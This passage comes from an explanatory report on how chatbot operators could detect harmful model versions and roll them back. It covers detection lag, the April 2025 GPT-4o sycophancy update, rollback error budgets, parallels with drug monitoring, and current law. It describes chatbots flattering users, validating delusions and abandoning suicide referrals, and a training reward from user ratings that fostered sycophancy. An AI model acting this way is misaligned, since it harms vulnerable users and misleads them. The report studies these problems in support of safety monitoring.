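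Finally, a flagged user may have been ill for years before opening the app. If a new version attracts more people with psychosis, the share of user-weeks flagged will rise even if the version harms nobody. Counting new cases helps with this. Mengesha and colleagues recommend first deciding who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For the number-plate case, a study might take people who use the new version and had no flagged week in the past two months, and count how many have two flagged weeks in the next month.

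Some of those people would have become ill anyway. If the operator randomly assigns users to the old and new versions, such cases should be about equally common in both groups. Suppose there are 30 new cases per 100,000 users with the old version and 36 with the new one, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance. The extra six are then due to the new version, although nobody can tell which of the 36 people they are.

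Even then, rather than making six more people ill, the new version may have made six more people willing to describe symptoms they already had, which could be the first step toward getting help. To tell the difference, the operator would have to ask people in both groups about their sleep, their certainty and their control over their chatbot use.

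## How long it takes to notice that a model version is harming users

The detection lag is the time from the start of a harmful change in a model until its operator can recognize the change. Even an operator that randomly assigns users to an old and a new version has to wait until the two groups differ, and people keep using the new version in the meantime. Once it recognizes the change, the operator needs more time to decide what to do and to do it.

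| Stage | What has to happen | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The version's replies harm someone | 6 weeks |
| Showing | The harm changes something the operator measures | 1 week |
| Gathering | Enough cases accumulate to rule out chance | 2 weeks |
| Deciding | Staff agree that the version is responsible and should go | 1 week |
| Acting | Engineers return users to the previous version | 1 day |

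In this example the detection lag is nine weeks, and the version stays in use for just over ten. The number of people harmed grows with every week:

people harmed ≈ users × extra risk per user per week × weeks in use.

With 500 million users and an extra risk of one in 100,000 per week (also invented), that is 5,000 people a week, or about 50,000 in ten weeks. Halving the delay would spare as many people as halving the risk. "Risk" must mean the chance of starting on a course that ends in harm, because someone three weeks into a delusion when the version is withdrawn may still get worse.

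### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed its best-known rollback about five days after the release began. The company started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff spent two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

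Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of this behavior. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

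The problem began in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

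The tests before launch did not reveal the problem. OpenAI's offline tests covered subjects such as math, coding and general chat, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. No test that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so a model that praised every bad business plan could still have passed. A method for testing sycophancy already existed, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

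OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. The results were good. Four employees recall in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model, so a high score on them partly confirmed that the training had worked and didn't show whether the replies helped people or only pleased them.

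The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the new version and thought it felt off, too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The company launched the update because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

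### Whether OpenAI would have noticed a milder change

People noticed the problem with the April update quickly because a single reply was enough to show it. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The update also reached everyone within two days, so users could compare it with the ChatGPT they had used the week before, and their complaints came at the same time. OpenAI withdrew the update because of how it talked, without having to wait six weeks for a user to develop a delusion.

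A milder change lasted much longer. The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, as CEO Sam Altman acknowledged when he complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. In March, he and other executives had received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not yet for psychological distress.

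OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August 7. Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversations with ChatGPT about mathematics began on May 6, a week after the rollback was complete.

Under the earlier formula, a mild change can do more damage than a blatant one if it stays in use longer. At an extra risk of one in 100,000 per week, five days of the April update would have harmed about 3,600 of 500 million users. If the March version had been only a quarter as dangerous but had stayed in use for the 19 weeks or so until GPT-5, nearly 30 times as long, it would have harmed about 24,000. These risks are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

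*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users to measure how long people outside OpenAI could take to notice a slow change. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out on May 13, 2024. The share of posts about attachment grew from 0.6% in January 2023 to 3.8% in April 2025.

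The researchers then replayed the posts to find out when someone watching the forum could have known. Their method raises an alert when a topic's share of posts rises more than 5% above its past level and chance is an unlikely explanation. If an analyst repeats an ordinary statistical test every day, false alarms become increasingly likely. This method keeps the total chance of a false alarm for the topics it tracks at or below 10%, however often the analyst looks. It raised an alert about therapy posts on October 29, 2024, 24 weeks after GPT-4o's release and six months before the April update.

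This result is probably optimistic, because the researchers already knew which topic to watch. When they used topics learned only from the forum's first 16 weeks, the method never raised an alert. More posts about therapy also don't necessarily mean more harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

Gathering evidence took much of the 24 weeks. The forum had about 125 usable posts a day, and only around one in 100 was about therapy, so the researchers had roughly one relevant post a day. OpenAI had access to the conversations themselves and could have gathered far more evidence in an afternoon.

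Dai and colleagues also mention a rollback in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, because more of its content was triggering flags. In that case, the company was already counting flagged content, so it could detect an increase.

### What 185 reports suggest about how long harm takes

There is little good evidence on how long serious harm takes to develop. The largest collection of cases is in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 185 reports submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusional beliefs. In 39 cases the person had been in hospital, and four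 reports described a suicide.

The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, and the median length of symptoms was four months. These figures describe largely different people, so the eight-month difference doesn't measure how long harm takes to develop. Only 64 reports gave a length of use, and users themselves wrote 59 of them. Of the 84 reports that gave a length of symptoms, other people wrote 67. Some people also still had symptoms, so the four-month figure covers only how long symptoms had lasted so far.

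Length of use includes any time before problems began. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025, and he died by suicide in April.

Other cases developed at different speeds. Brooks's delusion took hold within days. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at an emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations after a week of illness. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including some that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so the chatbot may not have been the main cause.

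Of the Human Line Project reports, 86 gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. This coincides with the sycophantic versions of GPT-4o. But Morrin and colleagues point out that chatbot use was also growing, and that OpenAI introduced memory across chats in the same month as the April update. The timing of the survey may also have contributed. The form opened in August 2025, people were most likely to report recent harms, and it closed before it could receive many cases from 2026.

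Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm, and nobody verified what they wrote. The reports, which Morrin and colleagues call preliminary signals, therefore can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The reports do suggest that serious cases can take months to come to light, partly because the person affected may be the last to recognize the problem. Loss of insight appeared in 60% of the reports by other people but only 22% of those by users. An operator that relied on users to report their own delusions would probably hear about many of them late.

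### When numbers are the bottleneck

A small test group may contain too few cases to reveal even a large increase. At the 0.07% weekly rate that OpenAI estimated for signs of psychosis or mania, a group of 10,000 people would contain about seven users with such signs in a given week. If a new version doubled the rate, the operator would see about 14 in the group using it and seven in an equally large group using the old version, a difference that chance could easily produce.

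Suppose the operator compares two groups of equal size and expects λ flagged users in the group with the old version. The smallest relative increase δ that it would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly the solution of

δ = 2.8 × √((2 + δ) / λ).

The table applies this to groups of different sizes, assuming a detector that makes no mistakes.

| People in each group | Flagged in one week with the old version | Smallest increase likely to be detected |
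|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | about 220% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 53% |
| 1 million | 700 | 16% |
| 9 million | 6,300 | 5% |

With only 10,000 people per group, the rate would have to more than triple for the test to detect the change. The approximation is rough for counts as small as seven, but a more exact calculation wouldn't make the test sensitive enough. Ten weeks would bring about 70 flagged user-weeks but less than ten times as much information as one week, because many would come from the same people. Someone with psychosis in one week often still has it in the next.

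A company with 900 million weekly users could compare two groups of 9 million, each 1% of the total, and detect a 5% increase in flagged users within a week, if the increase had happened by then. If the harm takes six weeks to develop, like the delusion about number plates, both groups will have about 6,300 flagged users in the first week, nearly all of whom were already unwell. Larger groups would not help, because the harm would not have developed yet. A large provider is therefore limited mainly by how long harm takes to develop, while a small one may also never gather enough cases.

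Group size becomes a problem again for the rarest outcomes. If a version caused one extra hospital admission per million users a week (an invented rate), a group of 9 million would have nine extra admissions each week, which would be hard to detect among the admissions that would have happened anyway.

An operator can shorten the wait by monitoring the chatbot's replies, as Akpinar and colleagues propose, because the replies change on the day of the release. However, a change in the replies may never hurt anyone.

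### Which version was responsible

By the time a slow harm can be counted, the person has often used several versions of the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. Someone who used ChatGPT for 12 months, the median in the Human Line Project reports, could have used all five.

The changes have since come faster. On May 5, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which made more use of what users had said before. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a change to the model's style on May 28. The improved personalization began to reach free users on June 9, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). If a free user's delusion developed over the six weeks from May 5, all three changes would have happened during that time.

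Different people also use different versions at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying users could keep the older default for three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that the available models depend on the user's plan and how far a release has progressed, and that ChatGPT may switch to another model when someone reaches a usage limit. To know what a person was exposed to, the operator has to record which version produced each response.

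A model's public name isn't enough to identify the version that is harming users, because a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared tests of GPT-5 from early October 2025 with results from mid-August and found that its behavior had completely reversed. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times, which suggests that the test itself had not changed much.

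Memory can also carry harm from one model version to the next. If one version encourages a man to see messages in number plates and ChatGPT saves a note about his "discoveries", the next version will read that note and may continue a delusion it would not have started. OpenAI found cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

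Even a fault that users notice immediately can be hard to trace when changes overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes complaints in the spring of 2026 that the company's coding tool had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced them to three separate causes.

| Change to Claude Code | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
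| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Much of the delay in fixing the reduced reasoning came from deciding what to do. Users complained soon after the change, but Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, and reversed the default only after hearing from more customers. These users were programmers who knew what good output looked like, while people whose chatbot has become slightly too agreeable may see nothing to complain about.

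If an operator keeps a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old version, notes saved before the split should be about equally common in both groups, so they won't bias the comparison. But if harm takes six weeks to appear and updates arrive every three, that 1% has to skip at least two updates, and the comparison measures their combined effect. If the people who received the updates do worse, the operator still doesn't know whether a single update or the combination caused it.

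### What drug and vaccine monitoring can offer

Medicine regulators have long dealt with harms that are both rare and delayed. Trials before approval are usually too small and too short to find them, so regulators keep collecting evidence once a product is in use. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) call this monitoring the closest analogue to tracking chatbot harms that build up over months, such as dependence. They also cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after release.

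Monitoring usually starts with reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects suspected side effects from doctors and patients, who don't have to prove that the drug caused them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the scheme to mental health harms from AI, and notes that regulators could make such monitoring mandatory.

Reports alone can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Analysts often compare proportions instead:

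reporting ratio = share of reports about this product that mention the reaction / share of reports about other products that mention it.

Suppose 12% of reports about a new chatbot version mention delusions (30 of 250), compared with 4% of reports about other versions (40 of 1,000). That ratio of 3 would be a reason to investigate, but a newspaper story about delusions and the new version could produce the same ratio.

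The next step is to check medical records. For a vaccine, researchers can count how many people developed a condition in the weeks after vaccination and compare that with the number expected without the vaccine. They can also compare those weeks with other periods in the same people's lives, which controls for lasting differences between people, such as genes or a chronic illness. They can repeat the test regularly as new records arrive, using a correction for repeated testing like the one in the Reddit study.

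These methods depend on knowing who received what and when. A vaccination has a date, and the clinic can record the batch number. Chatbot use continues for months and doesn't appear in medical records unless someone mentions it to a doctor, and most users couldn't name the version they talked to. To make the same comparisons, a regulator would need the operator's logs and users' consent to link them to health records. The record linkage proposed in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* would keep identifiers separate from the data and strictly limit access.

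Illness can also change how much a person uses a chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to one, so heavy use just before an admission could be an early symptom as well as a cause. Vaccine researchers have less trouble with this, because falling ill doesn't usually lead people to get more vaccinations.

In other ways, a chatbot operator has an easier task than a drug regulator. Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients choose who takes it, so researchers have to adjust for how those people differ from everyone else. An operator can randomly assign millions of people to two versions and log every response each person receives.

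## How a rollback threshold could be set on user-level harm

Comparing two randomly assigned groups every week can lead to a rollback only if someone has decided how large a difference is too large. The operator should set this threshold before the release, as with an ordinary error budget.

### What an indicator needs before it can trigger a rollback

A rollback helps only if the old version would do less harm, so the indicator that triggers it has to change with the model version. Night-time use is a poor indicator by itself because it also rises during exams and heat waves. Attachment is a better one because, in the British trial, people who talked to warmer versions of the same model were sadder when the week's conversations ended.

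The indicator also has to change before serious harm occurs. A rise in hospital admissions would be convincing evidence against a chatbot version, but it would appear only after users had been seriously harmed. Signs of mania in a user's messages can appear earlier, though not always early enough.

The operator also needs to keep some randomly chosen users on the old version as a comparison group. Otherwise, if flags rose in January, the operator couldn't tell whether a bad update or a hard winter was the cause. News reports and complaints don't provide this comparison, but they can still prompt an investigation.

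Finally, the operator has to know how often the rule would trigger a rollback when nothing is wrong. It can find out by repeatedly splitting users of the old version into two random groups and applying the rule as if one group had a new version. Both groups have the same version, so every alarm is false. If one indicator raises an alarm in three of 100 such trials, the operator can expect to withdraw about three in every 100 harmless releases. With ten independent indicators, each with that false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per release would be 26%, so only one or two indicators should be able to trigger a rollback by themselves.

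### Checks at three speeds

No indicator both responds quickly and measures something close to the harm, so an operator would need several. The scheme below combines existing methods, and no operator is known to use it.

| Check | When results arrive | What the operator compares | What a bad result can trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-conversation tests | Within days, before release | Both versions in the same simulated and replayed conversations | Blocking the release |
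| Weekly user-level rates | Every week after release | Share of users flagged with each version | Rollback |
| Surveys and clinical reports | After one or more months | Sleep, loneliness and control over use in both groups, plus cases that clinicians report | A halt to wider release and an investigation |

The tests can block a release on fairly weak evidence because a mistake only delays the release. Withdrawing a version that hundreds of millions of people already use is more disruptive and should require evidence from users. The surveys and clinical reports measure the harm most directly but are too incomplete to trigger a rollback, so they should mainly be used to check whether a rise in the weekly rate reflects real harm.

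A recent experiment shows why the tests need more than one turn. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. In 99.7% of conversations the chatbot recommended help in its first reply, so a test of first replies would have found almost no difference between models. But the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

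For five of the chatbots, Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions, and every newer version gave up sooner than the older one. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. The researchers conclude that each release needs its own test.

But a threshold on persistence alone could block the wrong model. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Clinicians would have to decide what counts as a worse result before an operator could use it to block a release.

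One threshold for all users could also miss harm to a small group. Suppose teenagers are 5% of users (an invented share) and a new version raises their weekly rate by 100 flagged users per 100,000. The overall rate rises by only 5 per 100,000. Williams and Scurrell therefore propose separate baselines for different age groups, each with its own threshold for escalation. But rates are noisier in smaller groups, and more thresholds mean more false alarms.

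### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, except the baseline of 70 flagged users per 100,000 each week, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The operator decides that a new version may exceed the old one by an average of 7 flagged user-weeks per 100,000 over any four weeks. The error budget is therefore 7 × 4 = 28, and

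share of budget used = sum of (new version's rate − old version's rate) over the last four weeks / 28.

When the share reaches 100%, the operator rolls back.

| Weekly rate with the new version | Excess over 70 | Budget used after one week | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 3 | 11% | 21% | 43% |
| 77 | 7 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 84 | 14 | 50% | 100% | Already withdrawn |
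| 98 | 28 | 100% | Already withdrawn | Already withdrawn |

A release that produces 14 more flagged user-weeks per 100,000 than the baseline uses up the budget in two weeks. If a billion people have the release, that is 280,000 extra flagged user-weeks. If the operator first releases it to 1% of users, the excess is 2,800, and ten million people are still more than enough to measure it.

Small groups make the rule unreliable. With 100,000 people on each version, the operator expects about 280 flags per group over four weeks. If each week's flags fall on different people, the standard deviation of the difference between groups is about √(280 + 280), or 24, which is close to the budget of 28. If the same people are flagged every week, the standard deviation is twice as large. The table gives the chance that a harmless version would appear to have used up its budget at the end of four weeks.

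| People in each group | If different people are flagged each week | If the same people are flagged every week |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12% | 28% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 3% |
| 9 million | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The real figure would lie between those in the two columns. Checking the total every week, as the rule requires, slightly raises the figures in the first column. A small company with 100,000 users in each group would need a larger budget or a longer period, and either change would allow more harm.

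### When the classifier is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that every flag is right and no case is missed. Errors equally common in both groups mostly cancel out when the operator subtracts one rate from the other. The dangerous errors are those that change with the model version, and the trial with both groups on the old version can't reveal them.

| What the classifier does | Extra real cases per 100,000 each week | Measured excess | Result |
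|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 14 | 14 | Rollback after two weeks |
| Finds only half of the real cases in both groups | 14 | 7 | Rollback after four weeks |
| Wrongly flags 14 more users per 100,000 with the new version | 0 | 14 | Rollback of a harmless version after two weeks |
| Finds 80% of real cases with the old version but 69% with the new one | 14 | 0 | No rollback |

In the third case, the false positive rate has risen by only 0.014 percentage points. This could happen if the new version is more inclined to write fiction and its users' stories are mistakenly flagged as delusions. Human reviewers can catch the problem by checking a sample of flags from both groups without knowing which version each user had. If all the other flags are correct, reviewers will reject about one in six of the new version's flags.

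The last case is harder to catch because the missing harmed users are among those who weren't flagged, and reviewers can't check that group as easily. An operator should therefore treat a measured excess as a reason to act, but be more cautious about treating an excess of zero as proof of safety.

In their framework, Mengesha and colleagues label a trend "unclassifiable" when the evidence can't support a direction. A rollback rule could have a similar third result. If reviewers can't tell whether the classifier still works, the operator would pause the new version's rollout until they can.

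### A harm that appears only in week six

Suppose the new version behaves like the chatbot in the number-plate case, and no user's messages change enough to raise a flag until the sixth week. The excess is zero for five weeks and then 14 per week. If the operator watched only the first four weeks after release, the version would pass without using any of its budget. If the operator instead kept a running total of the latest four weeks, the excess would reach 14 at the end of week six and 28 at the end of week seven, when the rollback would begin.

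A staged release also limits the harm. If 1% of users get the version in week one and everyone else gets it in week five, a rollback at the end of week seven comes when most people have used it for only three weeks. Many of them will avoid a harm that takes six weeks of exposure to develop. If everyone had received the version in week one, a billion people would have had seven weeks of exposure.

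This works only if the operator can keep the groups separate for seven weeks. If it releases a second update in week four, it has to keep some people on the first update alone. Otherwise, it may have to withdraw a good update along with the bad one.

Even a well-run comparison with the previous version can miss a slow increase in harm. If the rate rises by 6 with each release, no single release uses up the budget, but after ten releases the rate has risen from 70 to 130. To catch this, an operator could also set a limit relative to a fixed reference, such as the rate a year earlier. That comparison is weaker because the users and their circumstances will have changed, so exceeding the limit should trigger an investigation rather than an automatic rollback.

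### What developers have promised and published

No major chatbot developer appears to have published a user-level harm rate at which it would withdraw a model. Companies may have internal limits, and OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini version over a rise in flagged content suggests it was at least monitoring how often content was flagged.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and might let volunteers try some models before launch. That April, it had given good numbers more weight than testers' doubts. But the promise covers only launches, and it gives no number that would block one or lead to a withdrawal later.

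In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases. It introduced simulated long conversations in 2026. These tests could serve as the first check in the scheme above. OpenAI publishes the scores but no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what score would stop a release.

Other developers have published useful measurements without setting a level at which a model should be withdrawn. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations gives rates per conversation, and a monitor built by Microsoft researchers counts risky replies, so neither gives a rate of harm per user. OpenAI's estimates of the share of weekly users in distress come closest to the per-user rate a threshold would need, but they don't compare model versions.

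Lawsuits may be one reason companies don't publish such a limit. A California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that it expected more. A company that published a limit of 7 extra flagged users per 100,000 could expect a plaintiff's lawyer to cite the number in court. But any company that releases a new version accepts an unknown amount of added risk, whether or not it writes down a limit.

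### What the law requires in late 2026

California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026 under SB 243. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them broadly, as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. This definition may include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

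From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. One user who receives 40 referrals adds as much to this total as 40 users who receive one each. The total will rise if a new version detects suicidal thoughts better, and it will miss cases where a version feeds a delusion without any mention of suicide. The law limits the report to the listed information, which does not include the number of users affected or the model version they had.

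A second California law comes closer to requiring a check on each release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). The assessment must cover severe psychological harm and summarize the results of any tests. If it finds that a modification increases the risk to children, larger operators must also get an independent audit before they release the modified chatbot.

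SB 1119 doesn't say how much added risk would make a release unacceptable, and it doesn't require operators to measure harm rates afterwards. Once someone proves a violation, courts can impose fines of up to $5,000 per affected child if it was negligent and $15,000 if it was intentional, so the maximum fine rises with the number of children affected. Unless a parent changes the settings, the law also limits a child to one hour of chatbot use at a stretch and two hours a day, and it bars the chatbot from carrying memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over.

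The European Union's AI Act relies on reports of individual incidents. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in another way. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the report must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Companies that sign the code must also watch news reports and research for incidents, and give users a way to report them.

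A separate duty to report incidents applies to AI systems with particular uses that the EU classes as "high-risk". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports covers only this duty. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed most high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, but that the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still start on August 2, 2026. Those powers include recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). European regulators can therefore force something like a rollback, but the rules don't specify a rate of harm at which they should do so.

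Incident reports suit cases where someone can connect a particular death or illness to a chatbot, but they fit the worked example poorly. A randomized comparison could show that a version adds 14 flagged users per 100,000 each week, but it couldn't distinguish those 14 from the 70 who would have been flagged anyway. The operator would have strong evidence of a problem but no chain of events to report. The rules on monitoring after release could fill this gap, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyze the data. They also note that California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

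### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgment

The argument for a fixed threshold is strongest when the harmful version is popular. A chatbot that makes people dependent also makes them come back, so a company deciding case by case would see an uncertain rise in harm and a clear rise in use. It could keep delaying a rollback to collect another week of data. In the worked example, each extra week with a billion users would add 140,000 flagged user-weeks.

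But a fixed threshold covers only what the operator thought to measure. The April 2025 update would have passed a strict rule based on OpenAI's launch tests, and the staff who doubted it were relying on judgment. Thresholds can also conflict. If a new version adds 14 users per 100,000 flagged for mania but reduces the number flagged for suicidal plans by 20, an automatic rollback might do more harm than good, and no formula can settle how to weigh the two harms.

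Williams and Scurrell would escalate findings by severity, so that one very serious incident could count for more than many mild ones. They also want regulators to add up mild signals, so that they can see slow-building harm before a catastrophe. An operator could do both by investigating immediately after a single suspicious death and using the weekly rate to detect milder cases.

The most defensible arrangement allows more discretion to stop a version than to keep it. Staff could block or withdraw a version at any time because something seemed wrong, even if every number was below its threshold. Once a version had used up its budget, the rollback would begin within, say, 48 hours unless reviewers from outside the product team gave written reasons for finding that the classifier was at fault or that the old version was more dangerous. Mistakes would still be possible, but the company could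 no longer keep a suspect version in use simply by failing to decide.

The operator would also have to choose the budget, because it can't be derived from statistics. Even an excess of 7 per 100,000 would mean 70,000 extra flagged user-weeks every week among a billion users. But a budget of zero wouldn't work, because about half of all harmless versions would exceed it by chance. The operator could reasonably start by applying the rule to several releases without acting on it, to learn how much the rates vary, and then set the smallest budget it can reliably measure.

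## What a rollback repairs and what it leaves behind

Suppose that at the end of the man's sixth week, the operator withdraws the version that agreed with him about the number plates and restores the previous one. The next morning he reports three new plates. The restored model may answer more skeptically, but he still believes the plates carry messages, and he still has his log. The chatbot may also have a saved note about his "discoveries". If he continues an old conversation, the restored model reads the earlier replies that agreed with him.

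The restored model may have the same fault. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI brought back in April 2025 was also sycophantic. An older model can also be much worse than the one it replaces. In the replay test by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behavior in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-4.1.

### Changing the model in the middle of a conversation

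When a user's model changes partway through a conversation, the new model continues a history that another model wrote. The same thing happens in a replay, so the replays are fairly good evidence about the first reply after a change. On the same harmful histories, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behavior more than three times as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still did better whichever one of the 18 participants Moore and colleagues left out.

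Simulated conversations also suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) paired conversations in which the user was delusional with similar ones in which the user was equally distressed but not delusional. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53–61% for three smaller models. In the conversations without delusions, all six models stayed below 6%, so testing only with distressed users who weren't delusional would have missed the difference between models.

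Replays and simulations don't measure what a reply does to a real person, so none of this shows that a user recovers. The statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to real chat logs gives a rough idea of what might remain after a rollback. After five delusional messages in a row, each endorsed by the chatbot, the user has a 56% chance of sending another. If he does and a restored model declines to agree, the chance that his next message is delusional is 47%, compared with 60% if the chatbot had agreed again. The old chatbot's influence fades within a few turns, but his own earlier messages keep the chance far above the 5% he started with. The calculation covers only one conversation and leaves out what he believes when he starts the next.

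Allan Brooks recovered after Gemini contradicted ChatGPT, but he had sought that second opinion himself. A user whose model changes without his knowledge might blame the chatbot's new skepticism on a bad day or on someone interfering with it.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

In the best-documented withdrawal of a chatbot model, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model rather than rolling back to an earlier one. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time and had it write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

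Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. The protests brought back a model that, by OpenAI's own account, did worse than GPT-5 on unhealthy emotional reliance.

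On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, so that share could have been several hundred thousand people, though OpenAI didn't specify which users it had counted.

The retirement did not end everyone's exposure. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the models remained available to developers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that people were making their own replacements. *After the lights go out* describes similar behavior after other shutdowns, with users saving their data, moving to another service and trying to recreate the persona there.

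### What users' distress can and can't show

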